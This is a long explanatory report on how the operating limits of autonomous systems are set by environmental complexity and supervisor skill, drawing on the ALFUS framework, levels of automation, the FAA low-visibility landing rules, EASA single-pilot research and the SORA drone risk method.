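# Scaling the operating limits of autonomous systems to environmental complexity and operator skill

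## What sets the limits of an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that senses its surroundings, decides and acts to reach a goal that people have set, without a person directing each step. Examples include airliners that land themselves in fog, delivery drones, driverless taxis and crewless ships. Almost all have limits on where and when they may operate. A manufacturer, operator or regulator specifies the conditions in which the system may run, and outside them it must stop, slow down or pass control to a person.

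The operating limits of an autonomous system should depend on the complexity of its environment and the skill of the people who supervise it. Environmental complexity is how hard the surroundings make the task. A machine copes more easily with an empty runway in clear weather than with a street full of cyclists. Operator skill matters because a capable person can get a machine out of a situation it cannot handle by itself. Regulators and engineers in aviation, road transport, shipping and defence have taken quite different views on how far each factor should move the limits.

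### The basic terms

*Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, by Osborne and Hawkins, uses the example of a driverless shuttle that carries passengers between an airport terminal and its car parks. Suppose its makers designed it for marked service roads, speeds below 30 kilometres an hour and any weather short of heavy rain. Those external conditions are its operational design domain (ODD), a term from the car industry.

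The airport will also want to specify what the shuttle carries, which mode it runs in and who supervises it, for example one trained staff member at a terminal desk for every three shuttles. Surroundings, task, mode of operation and supervision together make up the operating envelope, a term that engineers of autonomous ships use in much the same sense. Unlike an operational design domain (ODD), an operating envelope can include the supervisor's competence.

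The supervisor's job is to watch, assist or override the system, either on board or remotely. If a baggage cart blocks a shuttle's lane, the supervisor may provide remote assistance by confirming that the shuttle can go around it, while the shuttle keeps doing the driving. If the supervisor steers, control has passed from the machine to the person, which is called a takeover.

When heavy rain sets in, the person or system that must bring the situation under control is the fallback. This could be the supervisor, an attendant on board or the shuttle's own software. If it is the software, it needs a safe state to end up in, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. The shuttle might stop in a lay-by with its hazard lights on and its doors unlocked, but stopping the same way in the middle of a busy junction would not qualify.

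The standards body SAE International publishes the best-known scale of automation for cars, and its middle levels also differ in who or what provides the fallback. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road throughout and step in without waiting for a warning. At levels 3 and 4 the car does all the driving inside its operational design domain (ODD). At level 3 the driver may look away but must take over on request, while a level 4 car is its own fallback and can reach a minimal risk condition without help.

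Defining the limits of an operational design domain is harder than the shuttle example suggests. Osborne and Hawkins, safety engineers at the University of York, collected six published definitions of the term and found them too inconsistent to support a safety argument. They want engineers to describe the surroundings, the machine's capabilities and the scenarios it will meet together, because a change in any of them can make the others wrong. Their test case was a robot that delivers small packages in an office building. In laboratory trials, no single sensor could detect a cardboard box, a five-castor office chair and a transparent container in every kind of light. The robot could tolerate dim light alone, but a light level of 11 lux or less, combined with a lighting failure and a broken infrared camera, would leave it effectively blind.

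A limit of this sort depends as much on the machine's state as on the world's, and both can change during a single trip. Osborne and Hawkins therefore add a reduced domain between normal operation and an emergency stop. In this domain, the machine keeps operating under restrictions such as a lower top speed. They warn that if the switch happens at exactly 11 lux, passing clouds can repeatedly switch the restrictions on and off, so the threshold needs some margin.

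### Who does what

How skilled a supervisor must be depends on what the supervisor is there to do. Human-factors researchers use the term role allocation (or function allocation) for the division of sensing, deciding and acting between person and machine. They trace the field to a list of eleven statements in a 1951 report on air traffic control by a group under the psychologist Paul Fitts. The group judged people better at detecting faint lights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. They judged the machines of their day better at responding quickly and precisely, doing routine repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and calculating, and doing many things at once.

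Read literally, the Fitts list is an instruction to automate whatever machines do better than people. Critics such as Sidney Dekker and David Woods replied that people and computers have no fixed strengths to compare, because a new machine changes the work and creates new human weaknesses that its designers did not foresee. Fitts himself later called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading", as de Winter and Dodou (2011) point out in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They still defend the list as a rough theory that describes most of what engineers have automated.

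The list assigns each function only to a person or a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described a ten-level scale from one to the other. At the bottom, the person does everything. Around the middle, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. One level higher, it carries out the action unless the person stops it. At the top, the computer acts alone and decides whether to inform the person.

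In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) further refined the idea of levels of automation by splitting a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each with its own level. A collision warning in a car, for instance, automates the first two stages heavily and leaves braking to the driver. Parasuraman and his colleagues also proposed judging a design mainly by how it affects the person's workload and grasp of the situation, and by whether it leads them to trust the machine too much or lose skill.

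These scales describe the working relationship between an operator and a system, but not the conditions under which the system may operate. For example, an inspector may know that a system acts unless someone vetoes it, but not whether it is allowed to do so at night or with a trainee at the console.

### Adding the surroundings: the ALFUS framework

In 2003 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, began workshops to develop a common way of describing the autonomy of unmanned systems. Practitioners from more than 20 government organisations attended the first. The workshops led to the framework described in *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007). Its central idea is that a system's autonomy should be judged by the difficulty of its task and environment as well as by how little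 human help it needs. The paper gives the example of a washing machine, which needs no human help during a wash cycle but which nobody would call highly autonomous.

The three axes of ALFUS are mission complexity, human independence and environmental complexity. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks, the precision they need, time pressure and the amount of teamwork. Human independence covers the share of the mission during which operators intervene, how much of the plan they write in advance, and whether they give the machine a general goal or a string of waypoints.

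The working group's list of what makes an environment complex is long, and much of it reflects the US Army programme that the group was serving at the time. It includes:

- light, weather, sea state and terrain, with separate entries for things that stick up, such as bushes, and things that drop away, such as ditches
- the size, type, density and intent of the objects nearby, and plant and animal life
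- buildings, bridges, tunnels, walls and power lines
- noise and radio interference, which degrade sensors and communications
- change, including change that the machine itself causes, such as the dust that a vehicle throws up

Satellite positioning and fixed markers work in the other direction and make an environment simpler.

Huang and colleagues also wanted a measure of difficulty that would hold for any machine. They proposed a "solution ratio", the number of moves open to a robot divided by the number of those moves that serve its task. In a flat, empty field every move is correct, so the ratio is 1. Where no move is correct, complexity is infinite. But a railway track and a tunnel through rubble also both have a ratio of 1, though the tunnel is far harder to get through. So the group added a grade of difficulty that runs from open ground, through a bridge perhaps 5 percent wider than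 the vehicle, to a bridge too narrow for it.

The difficulty of terrain also depends on the vehicle and the weather. A large vehicle can cross a ditch that stops a small one, but it cannot fit on a narrow bridge that the small one can use. Clay is easy to drive on until it rains hard, and then a light vehicle may be unable to turn on it. An operating limit based only on terrain type will be too strict for some machines and too lax for others.

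The score on each axis runs from 0 to 10 and is a weighted average of scores on separate metrics. In the group's worked example, a reconnaissance vehicle that has to move to a standoff position scores 6 on one metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. The group computes (6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8, but a true weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give 7.1. The group left many questions open, including whether the weights should add up to a fixed number.

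The most useful part of ALFUS for setting operating limits is the suggestion by Huang and colleagues that a mission's risk grows with the gap between the capability it requires and the capability the system has, along any of the three axes. Where there is no gap, they expect a lower risk, though some may remain. They call this a postulate and offer no accident data for it. It does give operating limits a clear purpose, which is to keep a system out of places where it lacks the capability its mission requires.

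There is no axis for operator skill. The human independence axis measures how much help the machine needs, but barely reflects the quality of that help. Training and experience are mentioned only briefly, mainly as a reason why workload is hard to measure. The same vehicle on the same road could therefore get much the same score with an expert crew as with a barely trained one.

### The case against levels and averages

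In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, argued for abandoning levels of autonomy altogether. The task force had reviewed many of the Pentagon-funded studies on levels and concluded that they did designers little good and some harm.

The task force's main complaint was that a level describes only the computer, although what matters is how the computer and its operator work together. A mission also consists of many functions, some running at once, and each can divide the work between them differently. No single level fits a drone that holds its course unaided while a person chooses every target. The task force traced much of the trouble to a misreading of Sheridan's scale. Sheridan had offered it as a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given time, but programme managers treated its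 levels as milestones for developing the machine. The resulting designs were brittle and needed extra staff to cover the gaps.

The Defense Science Board task force proposed replacing levels of autonomy with three questions about each design: what the automation does for people at different ranks, how the division of work shifts during a mission, and which trade-offs the design makes. It expected the division of work to shift with environmental complexity and the time available to respond. One trade-off is between performing best in expected conditions and being able to cope with unexpected ones. In the task force's example, planners had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air, but demand rose to 85 around the clock, and it became common for 170 people to support a single patrol.

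Averages make matters worse because a high score in one area can hide a low score in another. In ALFUS, for example, scores of 5, 5 and 5 for mission, environment and independence add up to 15, as do scores of 2, 5 and 8 or 7, 2 and 6. A system with the last set of scores performs complicated missions in very easy surroundings, so its total would not justify allowing it on a busy street.

Huang and colleagues anticipated much of the Board's criticism. They reported that the group generally considered a single index too simple to convey a machine's capability. They noted that a vehicle with poor perception cannot support sophisticated tactics however well it plans, so the lower score should count in that case rather than the average. They also allowed for scoring single tasks and for values that change during a mission. Much of the criticism therefore applies more to how people used levels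 than to what levels require.

Some researchers still defend levels of automation as a design tool. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others can answer at least some doubts about its usefulness. De Winter and Dodou's defence of the Fitts list can also support the use of levels. They argue that finer-grained models of who should do what tend to work only for narrow applications, often only in the laboratory, and that theories stressing partnership between person and machine do not definitively settle what to automate.

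The Board has the stronger argument about how to design a system, but a rule about who may operate what, and where, needs categories that an inspector can check. The three perspectives and set of trade-offs do not provide them, so some kind of level is hard to avoid in a rulebook. The sensible way to correct the levels is to let the weakest relevant score set the limit.

### What a supervisor is worth

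Neither ALFUS nor its critics put a figure on how much a good supervisor widens the limits. A simple model, this report's own illustration, shows what such a figure would look like. Let h be the hourly rate of situations that the machine cannot handle, and p the chance that the supervisor resolves one of them in time. Then

harm rate = h(1 − p)

If a regulator will accept one harmful event per 100,000 hours of operation, the highest h it can allow is that rate divided by 1 − p.

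| Chance that the supervisor resolves a situation (p) | Situations missed | Highest permissible h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 hours |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 hours |
| 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 hours |

Harder surroundings raise h. If one supervisor misses one situation in 100 and another misses one in ten, the first could use the same machine in places where h is ten times as high, with the same rate of harm. Some rules allow wider limits for more skilled supervisors, while others require more skill in difficult surroundings. A designer can also remove the supervisor. With p at zero, the machine has to keep h down to 1 in 100,000 hours on its own, which usually involves reaching a minimal risk condition whenever it cannot continue.

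Skill in this sense is very hard to observe. To show with 95 percent confidence that the probability p of resolving a situation is at least 0.99, a supervisor would have to resolve about 300 situations in a row without a miss. At one situation per 1,000 hours, that takes 300,000 hours, or more than four working lives. Simulators can produce emergencies faster, but a person who expects an emergency is in a different state from one who has seen nothing happen for a month. Regulators therefore use licences, training courses and hours of experience as proxies for skill, though these may track it loosely.

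The model's worst simplification is to treat h and p as independent. Fog that obscures a camera's view also hides the hazard from the supervisor. Suppose that heavier traffic doubles h, from 1 in 1,000 hours to 1 in 500, and leaves the supervisor less time to react, so that p drops from 0.99 to 0.95. Harm rises tenfold, to one event in 10,000 hours, although neither change looks dramatic by itself. Adding machines also lowers p, since someone supervising several robots must get back to each within its neglect time, the period it can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The model also leaves out the harm supervisors cause by intervening when the machine was right.

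### When the machine rarely fails

A second link between h and p works against good machines. "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes it in industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is often the hardest part of the job. The operator has to monitor a machine that management installed because it does the work better than a person, and take over when it fails.

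Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect human takeovers to go badly. Manual skill fades without use, and so does knowledge, because people most easily recall what they use often. An operator who has only watched has also had little chance to learn how the process responds. People can effectively monitor a display on which very little happens for no more than about half an hour. Takeovers also tend to come when something is already wrong, so an operator whose skill has faded from lack of practice needs more skill than usual. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that hardly ever need a person, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She recommended a period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, regular practice on a simulator.

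Hypothetical values in the model illustrate the irony. If engineers improve a machine until h falls from 1 in 1,000 hours to 1 in 10,000, but the lack of practice lowers p from 0.99 to 0.9, the harm rate does not change. Bainbridge gave no rate at which skill decays, and in practice the loss of safety from reduced skill might be smaller or larger than the gain from the better machine.

The worry predates her paper. De Winter and Dodou note that Fitts's group, in its 1951 report, urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when they break down. The group also foresaw that pilots who routinely used automatic landing equipment might lose the skill of landing by hand, and it recommended that the human role be active.

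In what safety engineers call the control-room problem, operators in nuclear and chemical plants struggle to stay vigilant through long quiet periods, then have to act at once without the understanding or practice they need. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly, in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, expect the same problem in new fields as they adopt autonomous systems. Airline pilots and air traffic controllers are busy for much of their time at work, which keeps them aware of the situation. The supervisor of a highly autonomous drone has a job more like the plant operator's.

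Alexander and colleagues conclude that a supervisor who stands by to intervene is a safety function, and that whoever relies on that function has to show it will work when needed. This applies to every operating envelope with a person in it. They complain that people discussing autonomous systems often skip this step and answer every hazard with "the operator will prevent that", which in the model means assuming a high p without arguing for it.

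### The principle in law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers both operating context and operator skill in its rules on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Article 26(2) requires any organisation that deploys such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act gives no formula for how much more competence a harder context requires.

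Neither duty applies yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Even then, cars, aircraft, trains and marine equipment will be largely exempt from both articles because the Act leaves them to their own safety legislation. Military systems are entirely exempt. For most machines that move, each industry's regulators and engineers set the working limits.

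## Landing in poor visibility: limits that depend on the captain's hours

For more than sixty years, US airlines have had an operating limit that depends on both the weather and the captain's experience. In cloud or fog, a pilot or the autopilot steers the airliner along radio beams from an instrument landing system on the ground. Two numbers, the landing minimums, set the point by which the crew must see enough to finish the landing. The decision height is the height above the runway at which the crew must break off the approach and climb away, called a go-around, unless they can see the runway or its lights. The visibility minimum is the poorest visibility in which they may land. Well-equipped airports commonly have minimums of 200 feet and half a mile.

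Huang and colleagues drew up a long list of environmental factors for ALFUS. For landing in poor visibility, two numbers cover much of what matters because airports and air traffic controllers have already simplified the surroundings. Surveyors have checked the approach path for obstacles, controllers keep other aircraft away, and the runway has standard lights in standard places.

### The hundred-hour rule

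Section 121.652 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (*Landing weather minimums*, eCFR) sets higher minimums for captains who are new to an aircraft type. A captain who has served fewer than 100 hours in command of the type on airline flights must add 100 feet to the decision height and half a mile to the visibility minimum, even if they have 15,000 hours in other airliners.

At a runway with minimums of 200 feet and half a mile, a new captain's minimums are therefore 300 feet and one mile. If the visibility is three quarters of a mile, a captain with 99 hours in the type has to wait for better weather or divert, while one with 100 hours may land the same aircraft with the same autopilot.

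The extra height gives the new captain about eight more seconds to find the runway, judge whether the aircraft is lined up and correct its path. An airliner descending at the standard three degrees and 140 knots loses about 12 feet a second, so it is 16 seconds from the ground at 200 feet and 24 seconds at 300. In the model of harm as h(1 − p), the regulator assumes that p is lower for a captain new to the type and keeps h down to compensate.

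The rule has an exception for the alternate airport, where a flight goes if it cannot land at its destination. Minimums there are usually higher already, and a new captain need not add to them. But a new captain's minimums may never be lower than 300 feet and one mile, and the captain may not fly Category II approaches, which go below 200 feet, until they have the required experience.

Captains can also meet the 100-hour requirement sooner in two ways. Those with at least 100 hours in command of another airline type can replace up to 50 of the hours with landings in the new type, with each landing replacing one hour. Those whose employer flies large aircraft under the commuter and charter rules can meet up to half the requirement with non-commercial flights for the same employer.

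### From a check pilot's judgement to a number

The rule began as a standard clause in scheduled airlines' operations specifications, which set out what the regulator allows each airline to do. The clause already contained the figures of 100 hours, 100 feet and half a mile, but a company check pilot (a senior pilot who tests colleagues) could waive it by certifying that a captain was fit to use the normal minimums.

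In April 1960 the Federal Aviation Agency proposed to end the waiver. Its *IFR Landing Minimums for Pilots with Less than 100 Hours* (1960; IFR stands for instrument flight rules) reported that airlines varied widely in how they judged a captain ready and how much experience they wanted first. The agency's amendment of the same name (1961) added that some captains had been cleared after "only a small fraction of the required 100 hours". It wrote the limit into the regulations without the waiver, from 23 May 1961. The agency's parallel amendment covered large aircraft flown by irregular carriers, not all of which had the clause in their operating certificates.

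A check pilot who watches a captain fly several approaches measures something close to skill. Logged hours are a poorer measure, but they mean the same thing at every airline, and an employer cannot inflate them. Airlines had some reason to want to, since a restricted captain may have to divert from an airport where competitors are landing.

The scheduled airlines defended the existing arrangement, but most commenters supported a regulation, and most wanted check pilots to have no discretion. Some suggested giving credit for a pilot's earlier experience, general proficiency, knowledge of the airport or number of landings in the new type. The Federal Aviation Agency conceded that these ideas had merit, but replied that the factors could become so numerous, and so hard to convert into flight hours, that the rule would lose its effect. It also held that landing at the lowest minimums demands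 the greatest familiarity with the aircraft, which takes 100 hours to gain. It published no accident figures to support this and did not explain why it chose 100 hours over 50 or 200.

Seven years later the regulator, by then the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), accepted one of the substitutes it had refused. The FAA (1968) allowed landings to replace up to half the hours, because captains on short routes gain the desired experience sooner than captains on long ones. Several commenters objected that first-time captains also have to learn how to command, however many landings they make. The FAA agreed, and limited the credit to pilots who had already commanded another type of airline aircraft for 100 hours. Other commenters wanted to count instrument approaches, which are closer to the skill at issue. The FAA did not take this up because it was outside the scope of the proposal. The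 rule has never required any of the hours or landings to be in poor visibility.

### How well hours measure skill

Even with the credit for landings, captains can complete the 100 hours with very different amounts of landing practice. Suppose two captains both qualify for the credit and make every landing themselves. One flies one-hour trips and completes the requirement after 50 flights, with 50 hours and 50 landings. The other flies ten-hour trips and completes it after 10 flights, with only 10 landings. In practice, captains share landings with their first officers, so the long-haul captain may have made only about five when the restriction ends.

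A pilot's total hours also give little information about what the pilot did during them. Casner and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator and varied how much automation they could use in routine and non-routine situations. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised. They had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Performance on these mental tasks was related to how much the pilots' minds wandered while the automation was flying.

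The study tested only sixteen pilots in one simulator, and it examined how pilots retain old skills, whereas the hundred-hour rule concerns how they become familiar with a new aircraft. Still, the results narrow Bainbridge's warning that skill fades without use, because the pilots' manual skills held up better than their understanding of the situation. The results also suggest that pilots benefit more from an hour of supervising an autopilot if they pay attention, a difference that logbooks don't record.

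The best argument for the hundred-hour rule is that it adds to other checks. A captain has to pass training and tests to fly the type at all, and the rule then restricts them to easier weather until they reach 100 hours. If that is longer than a quick learner needs, the result is an occasional unnecessary diversion. Slow learners are the greater worry, because the restriction ends at 100 hours whether or not they are ready.

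### When the first officer is the new one

Inexperience with an aircraft type has played a part in at least one fatal airline accident. On 15 November 1987, Continental Airlines Flight 1713, a DC-9, crashed while taking off from Denver in a snowstorm, killing 28 of the 82 people on board. Both pilots were new to their roles on the DC-9. The captain had 33 hours in command of the type, and the first officer, who was flying, had 36 hours in it. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US accidents, found that the probable cause was the captain's failure to have the aircraft de-iced again after a delay, which led to a loss of control when the first officer raised the nose too quickly. It listed the absence of controls on newly qualified crews as a contributing factor. One accident is not enough to establish how fast risk falls with experience.

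Current US rules deal with an inexperienced first officer by changing which pilot flies. Section 91.1055, *Pilot Operating Limitations and Pairing Requirement* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2008), covers fractional-ownership flights, on which several owners share an aircraft under professional management. If the first officer has fewer than 100 hours in that role in the aircraft type, the captain must make all take-offs and landings when visibility is three quarters of a mile or less, unless the captain is a qualified check pilot. Airlines have a similar rule, section 121.438, which LegalFix's *Pilot operating limitations and pairing requirements* reproduces.

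These rules take in more of the environment than the hundred-hour rule for captains. According to the full text in Angle of Attack's *Pilot Operating Limitations and Pairing Requirement*, the fractional-ownership version also applies when:

- instruments beside the runway show a visibility of 4,000 feet or less
- water, snow, slush or ice on the runway may affect the aircraft's performance
- reported braking is worse than "good"
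- the crosswind exceeds 15 knots
- there is a report of windshear, a sudden change in wind, near the airport
- the captain thinks it prudent for any other reason

The flight can still go ahead in all of these conditions, so the operating envelope does not shrink. The harder work moves to the captain, who is presumably more skilled but may not be, because the same section requires only one of the two pilots to have 75 hours in the type. A captain with 20 hours could fly with a first officer who has 80, and the captain would still have to land on the icy runway. The regulator can also waive the 75-hour minimum for a new operator, a new kind of aircraft or a new base, where experience is short.

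### How equipment lowers the minimums

A captain's experience can change the landing limit by 100 feet in height and half a mile in visibility, and equipment can change it much more. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations* (2018) divides low-visibility approaches into three categories, using decision height and runway visual range, the distance a pilot can see along the runway.

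| Category | Decision height | Runway visual range |
|---|---|---|
| I | 200 feet or more | 1,800 feet or more |
| II | below Category I, down to 100 feet | below Category I, down to 1,000 feet |
| III | below 100 feet, or none | below 1,000 feet |

Standard Category I approaches generally need no equipment, maintenance or training beyond what instrument flying requires. For Category II, the FAA expects suitable runway lighting and navigation aids, a maintenance programme for the landing equipment and extra crew training. Standard authorisations also require an autopilot that flies the aircraft down to the decision height, an automatic landing system, or a head-up display, which projects guidance onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot. An airline can use the lowest Category II visibility, 1,000 feet, only if its aircraft are certified and maintained for Category III and its crews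 use automatic landing or head-up guidance to touchdown.

Better equipment on the aircraft can make up for fewer runway lights. A "special authorization" version of Category I allows a decision height of 150 feet and a runway visual range of 1,400 feet without lights along the runway's centreline or in its touchdown zone. The equipment required on the aircraft includes two independent navigation receivers, a radio altimeter and more capable flight guidance. The FAA bars single-pilot flights from using this version.

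The main concern in Category III is how the landing system behaves after a failure. A fail-passive system can fail without throwing the aircraft off its path, but a pilot then has to take over. A fail-operational system has enough redundancy to complete the landing after a failure. Crews using a fail-passive system have a decision height and must see the runway environment before going below it. With a fail-operational system, they can use an alert height instead. If a component fails above that height, they normally break off the approach, but below it the remaining equipment can complete the landing.

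The FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999) required no specific visual reference for landing from an alert height. If the weather worsened during the approach, a crew could continue to touchdown whatever the reported visibility, provided the aircraft had a fail-operational system for steering along the runway, it had shown no fault before the alert height, and the pilot thought it safe to continue. For a runway visual range below 300 feet, both the landing and the run along the runway needed fail-operational control. A later FAA authorisation template (2017) lists decision heights of 50 and 30 feet, alert heights from 200 down to 50 feet, and touchdown visibilities from 700 down to 300 feet.

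The fallback in every category is the go-around. It gets the crew away from the ground and gives them time, but it is not quite a minimal risk condition, because the aircraft still needs somewhere to land. The FAA requires aircraft on Category II and III approaches to be able to go around safely from any point before touchdown, except after failures so unlikely that designers may disregard them. Some go-arounds begin so low that the wheels may touch the runway, so designers have to check that this does not, for instance, trigger the automatic brakes.

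An automatic landing system has different limits from a pilot. Fog that blinds a pilot does not affect a radio receiver, but wind can be a problem. The FAA gave a 15-knot crosswind as an example of a limit that an airline's Category III authorisation might contain. Uneven ground before the runway can also make a radio altimeter's readings misleading, because the altimeter measures the height above whatever is directly below, so some airports need a separate evaluation for each aircraft type. Some aircraft also compare the published approach course with one calculated from stored data on the Earth's magnetic field, and the autopilot may disconnect if the two differ by more than about three or four degrees.

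Crews must still meet a standard of skill to qualify. The FAA expected captains to perform each required manoeuvre in training, and airlines to show their pilots what they would see, and in what order, when landing in the worst permitted visibility. A captain who qualifies can use the airline's full Category III minimums, but exceptional ability does not lower them further. For landing systems that combine automatic control with a head-up display as backup, the FAA stated in the same circular that changing from one to the other "should not require extraordinary skill, training, or proficiency".

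### A new captain in an aircraft that lands itself

Under the hundred-hour rule, a captain with 99 hours in command of the type is not allowed to land when visibility is below one mile, even if the aircraft can land itself in a runway visual range of 300 feet. After one more hour, a captain with Category III training can use the aircraft's full capability. The rule dates from a time when a safe landing in fog depended on the captain's handling of the aircraft, and its restrictions are the same whether a pilot or the autopilot flies the approach.

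There is still a case for applying the rule to automatic landings, because captains have to set up the system, notice when it misbehaves and decide when to go around, and familiarity with the type helps with all three. But the rule makes a new captain add the same margin whether flying by hand or monitoring a fail-operational system, although the two jobs demand different skills.

The FAA has considered relief for these captains. Its 1999 circular lists a training provision on credit for "High Limit Captains", the industry's name for captains with raised minimums. In 2012 the charter airline Omni Air International asked for an exemption to let its new captains use normal minimums if they used automatic landing equipment and accepted limits on crosswind and on how slippery the runway could be, at both the destination and the alternate airport. The FAA summarized the request in *Petition for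 Exemption; Summary of Petition Received* (2012) without taking a position on it.

Omni's proposal to replace the visibility limit with limits on wind and braking was sensible in principle. Visibility matters less when the aircraft lands itself, but wind and poor braking can still exceed what the automation can handle and leave a new captain with a difficult landing. However, to accept the proposal, a regulator would need evidence, which hours in command do not provide, that new captains monitor automatic landings about as well as experienced ones do.

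### One pilot at the controls in the cruise

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed using automation to reduce the number of pilots at the controls. In extended minimum-crew operations (eMCOs), one pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept, so that long-haul flights could carry fewer pilots. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) combines literature reviews, interviews, a survey and two simulator experiments.

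Under the proposal's operating limits, a solo segment could begin only if the autopilot was engaged, there were no serious failures, and no weather or airspace problem requiring both pilots was expected. If conditions changed, the pilot flying would end the segment and wake the other. Airlines in Europe already allow a pilot to nap in the cockpit during the cruise for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery. The solo segments would last 120 to 150 minutes.

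Waking a colleague is a slow fallback. Rutten and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. In their own experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator, they found no effect of sleep inertia on crew performance after an interrupted segment, and crews dealt with an engine fire as well as they did in normal two-pilot operation. But the experiment had few participants, and crews reported difficulty working as a team again after one pilot had slept. Pilots flying alone also reported being bored throughout.

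Another experiment, in an Airbus A350 simulator, tested how pilots handled failures and emergencies. When a passenger fell ill, pilots who woke their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited. One pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned. Most participants also struggled to keep to the fixed recovery period after waking, and several thought it unrealistic, especially for a captain who wakes during an emergency.

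The diversion error shows what a second pilot adds. If each pilot missed one error in ten and their lapses were independent, together they would miss one in 100, so letting one of them sleep would multiply the uncaught errors by ten. Real lapses are partly shared because both pilots read the same displays, so the loss is probably smaller. For several types of emergency, Rutten and colleagues concluded that equal safety would require a system or procedure to take over the cross-checking. They could not judge whether the manufacturers' planned systems would do this because the manufacturers had not supplied the details.

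In June 2025 EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". It named five areas of concern: detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks, and physiological needs such as toilet breaks. A new cockpit design could change this conclusion, because it rests on a lack of proof.

Pilots' organisations took a harder line. The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) told the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot make up for the absence of one. According to FLYER, the European Cockpit Association said the idea had stalled for now. In *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025), AFM expected Airbus to continue its research and linked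 the pause to union opposition. But AIN pointed out in *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) that EASA's January 2025 plan had already called for cockpit changes first.

EASA now intends to focus on introducing new cockpit technology on ordinary two-pilot flights. It will require evidence from these flights that systems that reduce workload or monitor a pilot's alertness are beneficial before it considers letting them replace a pilot. If a monitoring system fails to detect that one pilot has fallen asleep, a second pilot will still be in the cockpit.

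## Drones over people: rules that tie crew training to population density

A parcel or survey drone carries nobody, so regulators consider the risk to people underneath it and to other aircraft nearby. The main international method for assessing these risks is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). It starts largely from the population density below the flight and uses this to determine, among other things, how thoroughly the crew's training must be checked.

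The method comes from the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national aviation regulators. JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) sets out edition 2.5, which the EU adopted with small changes through EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

EU law sorts drone flights into three categories. "Open" flights, which use small drones that stay low and in the pilot's sight, need no permission. "Certified" operations, such as carrying passengers, are subject to rules like those for crewed aircraft. The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is for the "specific" category in between, which includes most inspection and delivery flights beyond the pilot's sight. The operator carries out the assessment, and the national aviation authority reviews it before authorising the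 flights.

JARUS chose safety targets meant to make drones no more dangerous to people not involved in the flight than crewed aviation is. The target for deaths on the ground is less than one per million flight hours. The target for collisions with crewed aircraft is less than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots are responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and less than one per billion where air traffic controllers are.

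### Scoring the ground

The operator first maps the area where the drone is meant to fly. The operator then adds a contingency volume around it, in which the crew can still bring a straying drone back, and a ground risk buffer around that, where the drone should come down if they fail. The simplest buffer is as wide as the drone's maximum flying height, so a drone that flies at up to 100 metres has a 100-metre buffer. Finally, the operator finds the highest population density in the whole area, so a route that crosses farmland and the edge of one suburb gets the suburb's score.

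That density, together with the drone's size and top speed, gives the ground risk class:

| People per square km | 1 m, 25 m/s | 3 m, 35 m/s | 8 m, 75 m/s | 20 m, 120 m/s | 40 m, 200 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled ground | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
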